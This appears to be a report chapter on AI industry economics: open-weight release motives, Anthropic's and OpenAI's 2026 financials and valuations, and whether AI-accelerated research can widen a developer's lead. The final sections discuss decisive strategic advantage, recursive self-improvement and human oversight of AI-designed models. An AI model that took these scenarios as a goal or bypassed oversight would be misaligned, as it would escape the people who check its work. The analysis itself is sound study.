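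Suppose customers pay $4 to a model developer and $6 to a cloud company for each task, and that $2 of the $6 is profit. At a total price of $10, they buy a million tasks a month. At $6, they would buy 2.5 million. If the cloud company gives away an equally good model and competition keeps the price of computing at $6, its profit rises from $2 million a month to $5 million. It could spend up to $3 million a month on the free model without earning less than before. If the cloud companies are short of chips and together can't run more than a million tasks a month, the price of computing rises to $10 instead. The cloud companies then receive the $4 that used to go to the developer, and customers pay the same total price as before.

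Nvidia also publishes models, called Nemotron, in some cases with the training data and recipes, and sells the chips that people run models on. For decades, software companies have given away some products to help sell others. Free web-server software helped the commercial internet grow, which increased demand for paid databases and cloud computing. Microsoft was once hostile to the free operating system Linux but later supported it on its own cloud.

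A buyer can have the same motive. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a group of medium-sized countries to pay for a shared open-weight model, one or two steps behind the frontier, so that their companies always have an alternative to the leading developers. One reader objected that if models will be cheap anyway, Europe shouldn't spend heavily on building another. The proposal makes more sense as insurance against developers raising prices or cutting off access than as a bet on earning a return.

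Releasing a model's weights for free can also weaken a rival. A company that earns little from selling models loses little by giving one away, while a competitor that depends on model sales has to cut its prices and has less to spend on its next model. But the free model also helps everyone else, including competitors in the company's main business.

The third motive is to attract users and developers. In August 2026 Hugging Face, a site where people share models, counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud, so some of that popularity turns into sales. Azoulay and colleagues add that the original developer can benefit from outsiders' improvements, and that openness may help the developer recruit researchers who want other people to use their work.

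### Meta's closed and open models

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for competition might be a single "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away for its own reasons. They had Meta in mind, though they doubted its openness would last. Gans also had little faith in a giant that gave its models away.

The doubts looked justified in April 2026. After years of publishing the weights of its Llama models, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing them and mostly kept the model for its own products, Fortune (2026) reported. But in August, according to Fortune (2026), Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and Meta said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market at the time.

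In October Meta released two models three days apart. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the company's most capable models, which developers can use through Meta's own service. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with downloadable weights. That model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and runs on Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

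This is less open than Azoulay and colleagues had imagined, because Meta kept its best model closed. It fits the motives above fairly well, since Meta makes most of its money from advertising and cheap models therefore threaten OpenAI and Anthropic more than Meta. But Patience sees a problem with combining a free model with a closed one. Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder through, and the free model will be good enough for many of the customers Muse Wonder would need.

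### The open letter of July 2026

Eight days after K3's release, a group of technology companies published a letter asking the US government to support open-weight models and avoid "premature restrictions" on them. Fortune (2026) describes Nvidia and Microsoft as its leaders, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. The copy on Nvidia's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), lists 25 signatories alphabetically and doesn't name a leader.

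The signatories argue that open weights create competition among cloud, chip and application companies as well as among model developers, and that this lowers costs and keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared". They also say open weights help customers avoid dependence on one supplier. They acknowledge that a developer can't control a model after releasing its weights, but think closed models also have dangers. They ask the government to act against unlawful extraction without restricting distillation itself.

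Many of the first signatories would profit from cheaper models. Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells servers, Microsoft rents out computing, and Box and ServiceNow sell business software that uses AI. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but the gains from lower model prices could go to these firms as well as to the public.

Self-interest is harder to see in the later signatures. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text with a much longer list of signatories, which includes Google, Amazon and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Willison counted 235 by August 2. Google and OpenAI earn money from closed models, which free ones undercut. But they also publish smaller open-weight models, and may have preferred competing with open models to inviting regulation.

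### When does openness help a competitor?

A developer that charges for its AI also has to decide how open to make it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice using a mathematical model with three companies and two periods. An established developer sets a fee and a level of openness, which includes documentation, tools and permissions as well as downloadable weights. An application company then decides how much work to put into adapting the developer's AI for its users. In the second period, a new developer offers a rival AI, and the application company can stay or switch.

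The application company's cost of reaching quality *Q* in the first period is

*cost = cQ² ÷ (1 + η)*

where *η* is openness and *c* measures how hard the work is. More openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the application improves, people use it more and the developer collects more fees. But some of what the developer reveals, such as published tools, also makes it cheaper to adapt the rival AI later.

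Experience works in the developer's favour. While running the first AI, the application company learns how it behaves, and that knowledge is useless for the new one. If *k* measures how much each unit of use teaches, and both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the application company stays when

*kQ ≥ η*

Openness therefore helps the newcomer win the customer when what the first developer has revealed is worth more than what the application company has learned from use.

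Xu and colleagues find that the established developer chooses among three strategies. With "Harvest", it charges a high fee, opens up fully and accepts losing the customer. With "Defend", it keeps the high fee but restricts openness enough to stop the customer leaving. With "Dominate", it charges a low fee so that heavy use builds experience, which lets it be fairly open and still keep the customer. The table applies their formulas to values from one of their illustrations, where the application company earns 5 per unit of use and openness can go up to 1.5. Profits are totals for both periods.

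| Strategy and strength of learning | First fee | First openness | Established developer's profit | Application company's profit | New developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (*k* = 0.10) | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.8 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| Defend (*k* = 0.20) | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.9 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Dominate (*k* = 0.25) | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.0 | 40.5 | 0 |

The developer is most open when learning is weak or strong, and most secretive in between. Defend is by far the worst strategy for the application company, which pays the high fee, finds the AI harder to adapt and stays with the same supplier. The developer earns only slightly more from Defend than from Harvest in this example, 7.9 instead of 7.8.

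Forcing the developer to be fully open can backfire. Under Dominate, the developer charges a low fee because it expects to keep the customer. If full openness means the customer will leave, the developer has no reason to keep the fee low and charges 2.5 instead of 0.5. Use of the application in the first period then falls, even though the AI is easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if this early loss exceeds the later gain from having a better alternative. With the values in the table, that happens only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value their analysis covers. Compulsory openness does no harm below that range, and it helps wherever the developer would have chosen Defend.

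A subsidy for using AI can also end up with the developer. In another illustration, the government pays 0.5 toward the fee for each unit of use. For some values of *k*, the developer responds by switching from Dominate to Defend, which raises its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The application company pays 2.0 after the subsidy, more than twice what it paid without one.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the two AIs are equally capable, that the newcomer always charges the low fee, and that there is only one application company, which doesn't plan ahead when it decides how much work to do. In practice, customers often switch to a better model whatever anyone has learned about the old one. The analysis fits Alibaba, which publishes Qwen's weights and charges for hosting, better than it fits Meta, which gets most of its income from advertising.

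Application companies can weaken this kind of lock-in by building tests and tools that work with any model. Xu and colleagues find that this makes it harder for developers to keep them as customers, which helps newcomers. But it can also make the Dominate strategy unprofitable, and the application company then loses the low fee that came with it.

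## What company accounts and valuations show

A developer's accounts should show what it keeps after paying suppliers and competing with rivals. Until late 2026, outsiders had little more than leaks and estimates. On October 26, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a US company makes before it first sells shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results (July to September), which Rijo (2026) covers in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

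### From $17 billion of revenue to a $23 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter and twelve times as much as a year earlier. The company still reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. The table shows what accounts for the difference between the quarter's revenue and its net loss, using numbers from Rijo and the research firm Sacra.

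| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | −9.86 |
| Other costs, such as salaries and sales | −4.6 |
| Adjusted operating income | 2.5 |
| Matching employees' donations | −2.0 |
| Share-based pay | −1.1 |
| Operating result | −0.57 |
| Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar items | −21.94 |
| Everything else | −0.8 |
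| Net result | −23.29 |

The entries for other costs, share-based pay and "everything else" are what remains after subtracting the published figures, so they are approximate.

Adjusted operating income was 15 percent of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. This replaces the figure in an earlier preview for investors, cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The preview gave revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11 percent, or about $1.8 billion.

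"Adjusted" means that Anthropic leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable charges. The donation charge may be unusual, but share-based pay is a normal cost of employing researchers whom rivals also want to hire, and owners bear it by giving up part of the company. The adjusted profit is calculated after deducting research and training costs, including spending on Anthropic's next models.

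Over the first nine months of 2026, $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and agrees to repay it with 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the share price rises to $300, the company owes shares worth $3 billion and has to record a $2 billion loss. No cash leaves the company, and the loss exists only because investors now think the company is worth more. Its older shareholders still give up something, since the company could have raised the same money later by selling fewer shares.

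Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over those nine months, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. About $2.7 billion of it came in the third quarter. Adding back the donation charge and share-based pay to that quarter's operating loss gives about $2.5 billion, so those two items explain most of the difference between the loss and the cash. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had $131 billion of it.

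### The margin on today's model and the cost of the next one

Anthropic reports a single figure for computing, which covers both serving customers and developing models, so its accounts can be used to set limits on the margin from serving a model but not to calculate it exactly. Computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Serving customers would have left 42 cents if it had used all of that computing, or 71 cents if half had gone to research and training. The true margin is somewhat lower, because serving customers also involves other costs, such as support staff.

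Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, of about 44 percent for the second quarter. That now looks low, because all computing, including research, cost only 48 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter. The margin was probably above 52 percent, unless PitchBook was counting substantial costs other than computing.

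Anthropic's serving margin suggests that developers can keep much of the return on advanced AI. Its customers paid at least 1.7 times the cost of the computing behind their answers, and perhaps more than three times, even though cheap open-weight models were widely available. Customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much by the end of September, even after subtracting those who left. Competition still had some effect. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 3.5 percent of third-quarter sales.

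The operating result suggests that appropriability is low, because after paying suppliers, staff and the cost of the next models, Anthropic had nothing left.

To choose between the two, we can ask what Anthropic would earn if it stopped developing models and only sold the ones it has. If half its computing goes to serving, it earns about $12 billion a quarter, or $48 billion a year, after serving costs. But a leading developer that stops releasing models would lose about 87 percent of its market share in a year, by the estimate given earlier. At that rate, the existing models would earn about $23 billion in total from then on if the market didn't grow, and about $70 billion if it quadrupled every year. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November, so nearly all of that value depends on models it hasn't built yet, and the cost of building them is as unavoidable as the cost of serving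 customers.

This doesn't settle the matter in favour of low appropriability, because growth distorts the comparison. Each quarter's revenue comes from models that Anthropic developed when it was much smaller, while each quarter's research is for models it will sell in a larger market. Suppose every model earns back twice its cost in the year after its development, and every model costs four times as much as the one before:

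| Year | Earned from last year's model | Spent on next year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion | $16 billion | +$16 billion |

The company loses more each year while its budget grows, even though every model earns twice what it cost. It makes a profit only in the fourth year, when its budget stops growing. A developer in this position could be a very good investment, but it will fall behind as soon as it stops increasing its budget unless its rivals stop too. If competition pushes budgets up until a model only just earns back its cost, the profitable year never comes. Accounts from the years of growth look much the same whether or not that year will come.

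### Computing that Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's agreements to buy and lease computing and infrastructure total about $895.4 billion. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, about $378 billion more before 2031, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of computing payments.

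Anthropic's computing commitments average about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. To keep computing costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need about $200 billion in revenue a year.

At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion in future revenue, about a fifth of the company's computing commitments for the next year. Kahn (2026) stresses this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, because many customers can leave at any time. By contrast, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of its seven largest infrastructure deals, which are worth $630 billion in total. If a rival releases a much better model, Anthropic could lose customers in weeks and still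 have to pay for the chips for years.

Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term agreements, which it says costs much more than its long-term supply. If the same computing had cost a third less, its adjusted margin would have been about 25 percent instead of 15. Long contracts can also protect a lead while chips are scarce, because rivals can't use capacity that Anthropic has already reserved.

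### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay.

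Together, Anthropic and OpenAI took in $27 billion in the quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of about $8.4 billion, so Anthropic's results are a poor guide to how developers in general are doing. Part of the difference between the two companies probably comes from ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, many of whom use it for free even though answering them costs OpenAI money. OpenAI has started showing advertisements to some users, and businesses now provide more than half its revenue.

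Comparisons between the companies often use annualised revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent month or so to a full year. For a growing company, this figure is higher than revenue over the past year, and it can change quickly. Sacra puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, well above four times its third-quarter revenue. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI reported about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

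### What the suppliers receive

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show more clearly where a developer's money goes. The journalist Ed Zitron made them public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's computing and owns part of the company. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI that year than OpenAI received from all its customers, and investors made up the difference.

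Nvidia's revenue in the three months to April 2026 was about three times what Anthropic and OpenAI together took in from July to September. Nvidia has many other customers, but the comparison fits the view that a large part of the money spent on AI goes to suppliers of scarce hardware.

Companies that own data centres have to pay for them long before they earn the money back. Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after investing in its business, shows the effect:

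*free cash flow = cash from operations − capital spending*

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash and its capital spending was only $482 million, which left about $3.45 billion in free cash flow. Capital spending was low because Anthropic mostly rents its data centre capacity. Its cloud partners buy the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80 percent of a data centre's cost, so that spending reduces their free cash flow instead of Anthropic's.

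Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on chips that will last five years and rents them to an AI developer for $3 billion a year after running costs. Its accounts spread the cost of the chips over five years, so they show a profit of $1 billion in the first year, although its free cash flow that year is minus $7 billion. If the developer pays for all five years, the cloud company makes $5 billion overall. If the developer fails after two years, the cloud company has recovered only $6 billion and has to find another customer for ageing chips. High profits at a cloud company during a building boom therefore depend partly on a forecast that AI developers will keep paying.

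Anthropic is taking on more of this risk itself. It plans to buy the chips for some dedicated data centres that other companies operate, which should cost less than renting at short notice. Its capital spending will rise, so its free cash flow in the first half of 2026 may overstate what it can expect in later years.

Some suppliers also gain from owning shares in developers. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026, in which Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion. That increase is more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Like Anthropic's loss on its notes, the gain is a paper change caused by a higher share price.

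### What a trillion-dollar valuation assumes

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. It sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

A common way to judge a valuation is to compare it with yearly profit. If profit grows at a steady rate forever, then

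*value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)*

An investor who wants 10 percent a year and expects profit to grow 5 percent a year will pay 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $20, for each dollar of annual profit. At that price, a company worth $1 trillion needs to earn $50 billion a year. The table shows what Anthropic's valuations would require. The revenue columns assume that 15 or 30 percent of sales is profit.

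| Valuation | Yearly profit needed | Revenue needed at 15% | Revenue needed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May 2026) | $48 billion | $320 billion | $160 billion |
| $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | $75 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| $2.15 trillion (December 3, 2026) | $107 billion | $720 billion | $360 billion |

The last valuation multiplies the share count implied by the November offering by $118.86, a record high share price reported by the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). The newspaper's own market value of $1.57 trillion must be based on fewer of the company's shares.

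Anthropic's adjusted operating income in the third quarter was about $10 billion on an annualized basis, before tax and share-based pay. It would have to rise nearly fivefold to justify the May valuation and more than sevenfold to justify November's. Investors also expect to wait for these profits and want a return for waiting. If Anthropic earns nothing for its shareholders until 2030, a $965 billion investment would have to be worth about $1.4 trillion by then to return 10 percent a year. Justifying that value would require an annual profit of about $71 billion.

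PitchBook reached a similar answer. It calculated that to justify a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. The revenue target is five to seven times Anthropic's current revenue, which isn't outlandish for a company that grew by 47 percent in one quarter. The margin matters at least as much. PitchBook estimates that a gross margin below 35 percent would lower a fair valuation by 70 to 81 percent. Anthropic could therefore meet the revenue target and still disappoint its investors if competition pushes prices down towards running cost.

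Investors can value a company highly even if they think large profits are unlikely. If Anthropic has a one in ten chance of earning $500 billion a year and otherwise earns nothing, its expected profit is also $50 billion. Some investors may be paying for an unlikely but enormous success, such as a rapid acceleration of Anthropic's own research, a possibility mentioned in the filing. Others may expect Anthropic to be an ordinary, very profitable software company. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, rose to $114.99 and were back near $95 by the afternoon. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quotes a comment attributing the swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about future profits.

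The share price is also a poor measure of returns that anyone has already received. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that the company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and that existing shareholders sold the other 24 million or so for roughly $2 billion. Some of them had sold shares earlier, but most of their gains still depend on what later buyers will pay. Nordhaus's analysis of the dot-com boom is a reason for caution about those gains.

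### How much do users gain?

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated users' gains from generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, and the average answer was $98. With about 82 million adult users, this comes to roughly $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024.

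That method captures the benefits people get from free products, which sales figures miss. But people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the estimate may be too high. The estimate also covers only personal use in one country, and it predates the coding agents that earn Anthropic much of its money. Business customers are harder to study because a company that saves money with AI may have to pass the saving on to its own customers, as in the earlier example of the accounting firm.

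Nobody can yet compute the developers' share of the value created, because there is no good estimate of the total for 2026 and the amount developers keep depends on how one counts research spending. Anthropic keeps a lot if one subtracts only the cost of serving customers, but nothing after all operating costs. OpenAI's share after all operating costs is negative, because its investors are paying for part of what its users get.

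If Anthropic captured 2.2 percent of the value it created, Nordhaus's historical average, then its adjusted income of $2.5 billion in the third quarter would imply a total of about $116 billion. Everyone else would have gained nearly $7 for each dollar that customers paid. A gain that large is easy to believe for a programmer who finishes a week's work in a day, but not for a company that replaced a cheap translation service with a slightly better one.

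## Whether AI that speeds up AI research can make a lead grow

Some of Anthropic's investors may be betting that Claude will speed up the company's research so much that rivals can't keep up. Followers have stayed within several months of the leaders partly because copying an advance takes less work than making it. A developer whose AI does most of its research might make new advances faster than rivals can copy the old ones. In the full version of this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research.

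### The debate before there was evidence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. His answer depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In earlier technology races, such as the one for nuclear weapons, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The leader will probably finish the transition before anyone else begins if it takes days, but several projects will probably go through it side by side if it takes decades.

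The economist Robin Hanson argued against a runaway leader in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that one AI could rewrite its own software, become better at rewriting it, and soon outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson replied that useful innovations are numerous and mostly small. He argued that no single team produces more than a fraction of them, and that they spread through trade, copying and people changing jobs. On this view, a project that relied only on its own discoveries would fall behind others that shared theirs.

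Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a project could win this way even if progress was gradual. When progress is faster, each month of a lead means a larger gap in technology. Suppose an army with weapons 30 years ahead of its enemy's would win easily. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage. The leader can also read everyone else's research while hiding its own, so the sharing Hanson describes may help the leader most.

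A project that hides its work still has to buy chips, electricity and other people's technology. Competitors that sell their inventions earn money to buy more of these, so the secretive project needs investors who will wait. Anthropic had $131 billion in June 2026 and raised about $79 billion more in November. Together, these sums would pay for less than two years of the computing it has promised to buy from late 2027 onwards. That could be long enough if progress is very fast, but Anthropic would need a lot of new money to go much longer without selling to customers.

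Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that being first with a technology has rarely mattered for long. Edison's early lead in electricity didn't make his heirs rulers of the world, and other countries soon had electricity too. The American lead in cars lasted for decades and helped in the Second World War, when the German army still depended heavily on horses. But Germany also had less oil and industry, so it is hard to tell how much the lead mattered. Alexander makes an exception for AI that improves itself so quickly that a few months' lead becomes enormous.

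### How a constant lag can hide a widening gap

If a capability doubles every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind, then

*leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/D)*

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software. At that pace, a leader with a four-month lead can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as the follower can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lead stayed at four months, the leader could handle tasks 16 times as long as the follower could.

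Even if time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate and a follower stays four months behind, the gap in hours grows. The best public models have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, so the follower's would be about 12.5 hours. A year later, the two would be at about 270 and 126 hours, and the gap would have grown from about 15 hours to nearly 150.

The ratio rises from 2.2 to 16 only if the follower stays four months behind while research speeds up. If the follower spends all four months on research that AI can speed up, the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time and the ratio stays at 2.2. If it spends two of those months waiting for the leader's release or for a training run to finish, the lag can't fall below two months. With research going 3.6 times as fast, the doubling time would then be one month, the lag about 2.6 months, and the ratio about 6.

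### When the leader speeds up

Now suppose that only the leader gets faster. Measured in months of the follower's work,

*lead after t months = starting lead + (leader's speed − 1) × t*

A leader that starts four months ahead and works at double speed for six months does 12 months of work while the follower does six. Its lead grows from four months to ten. At the old doubling time of 3.6 months, that raises the ratio of their capabilities from 2.2 to about 7.

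Published estimates of the catch-up lag would mostly miss this, because they measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. In this example that was only five months ago, but the follower needs another ten months to reach the leader's current level.

The example also leaves out copying, which helps followers more as the gap grows because there is more to copy. Suppose the follower's own research moves at half the leader's old speed, and copying closes an eighth of the gap each month. The lead stops growing when the follower's research and copying together match the leader's pace:

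*steady lead = (leader's speed − follower's own speed) ÷ share of the gap copied each month*

| | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | Share copied each month | Steady lead, in months of the leader's old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI speeds up research | 1 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 4 |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 2 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 12 |
| Both double their speed | 2 | 1 | 1/8 | 8 |
| Only the leader doubles, and it hides twice as much | 2 | 0.5 | 1/16 | 24 |

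In these examples, a single speedup increases the lead by a limited amount. The lead keeps growing only if the leader keeps accelerating or copying gets harder. When both companies double their speed, the leader ends up twice as far ahead as before, but it still passed the follower's current level only four months ago, so a standard measurement of the lag would show no change.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

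METR spent months examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

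Their public evidence is mainly Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more likely, whereas the released models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower, at 1.5 times or more in the document it released with Claude Opus 5.5.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If that is the real reason, Anthropic believes competitors could use what it knows, so its lead depends partly on secrecy. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several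 plausible interpretations.

Anthropic can double its speed without pulling away from every rival if some of them speed up too. Suppose a follower had started three months behind in October 2025 and kept to the old pace while the leader doubled its own. By July 2026, the follower would have had the capability the leader had six months earlier. Yet when Kimi K3 came out that month, it was less than three months behind GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot had therefore probably sped up too, whether through its own research or by distilling American models. Anthropic's private lead could still have grown, because this comparison uses only released models and one set of tests, and it measures Moonshot just after a release, when its gap is smallest.

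### What Anthropic has told investors

Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in Anthropic's October filing as "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI. In his paraphrase, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

In November, Anthropic warned that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration of its research while it was happening and might miss another, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that it may soon reach a threshold in its safety policy for dramatically faster progress due to AI. It based this on expectations for its next models and said that no current model had reached the threshold.

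Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup. That is close to what METR found. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

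The filing is weak evidence that recursive self-improvement is near, because a company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful. Anthropic also has legal reasons to disclose risks, even ones that may never materialise. It said that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible. If the people who check Claude's work can't speed up as much as Claude does, this promise will slow Anthropic down compared with a rival that hasn't made it.

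### Faster researchers with the same chips

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, because progress also comes from using more computing power. Suppose half of a developer's progress comes from better methods and half from more chips. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods supply two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

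Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

*research output = √(labour × experiment computing)*

Tripling output with the same chips then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. Anthropic has also been using up its easier ideas faster than before, so Cotra's best guess for the current boost to labour is about ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimate 12 times.

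Cotra means that each researcher would, in effect, live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and often duplicate one another's work. But Cotra's estimate works backwards from METR's twofold figure, so it isn't separate evidence that progress has doubled. The agreement with Anthropic's staff is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

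The same formula shows how scarce chips can hold research back. If computing power for experiments stays the same, ten times the labour produces only 3.2 times the research, and 100 times the labour produces ten times. The limit may be stricter if labour can't replace experiments at all. An AI agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but a run that needs three weeks on a given set of chips still takes three weeks. Running many small tests helps, but they can miss methods that work only at a large scale.

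Research progress can also grow more slowly than code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half stays the same, even instant coding can only double the research that person finishes. Agents can also lead people to test more bad ideas by making tests easier to run.

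### When better AI runs into harder problems

Recursive self-improvement accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one. Suppose doubling an AI's capability doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes three and the third takes 2.25. At that rate, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within 16 months, which can't happen in practice, so some other limit would have to slow progress. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the times are four, six and nine months, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

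Scarce chips can reverse the result. If doubling the AI's capability doubles the labour but the number of chips stays fixed, research goes about 1.4 times as fast under Cotra's formula. The doubling that took three months in the faster case now takes about 4.2 months, and the next takes 4.5. So when new ideas become moderately harder to find, the result can be an explosion or a gradual slowdown, depending on how well AI labour can substitute for experiments.

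In the faster case, a small lead becomes very valuable, even if the follower is on the same path and makes no mistakes. A follower four months behind starts with half the leader's capability. After about a year, the leader has finished five doublings and the follower about two and a half, so the leader is about 5.5 times as capable as the follower, up from twice as capable at the start.

Nobody outside the leading developers can tell which case is closer to the truth. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Cotra calculates that the acceleration would produce superintelligence within a year if it continued on trend. That extrapolation relies on very few years of data, and the early acceleration may be hard to repeat, for example if developers first applied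 agents to work that was easy to automate.

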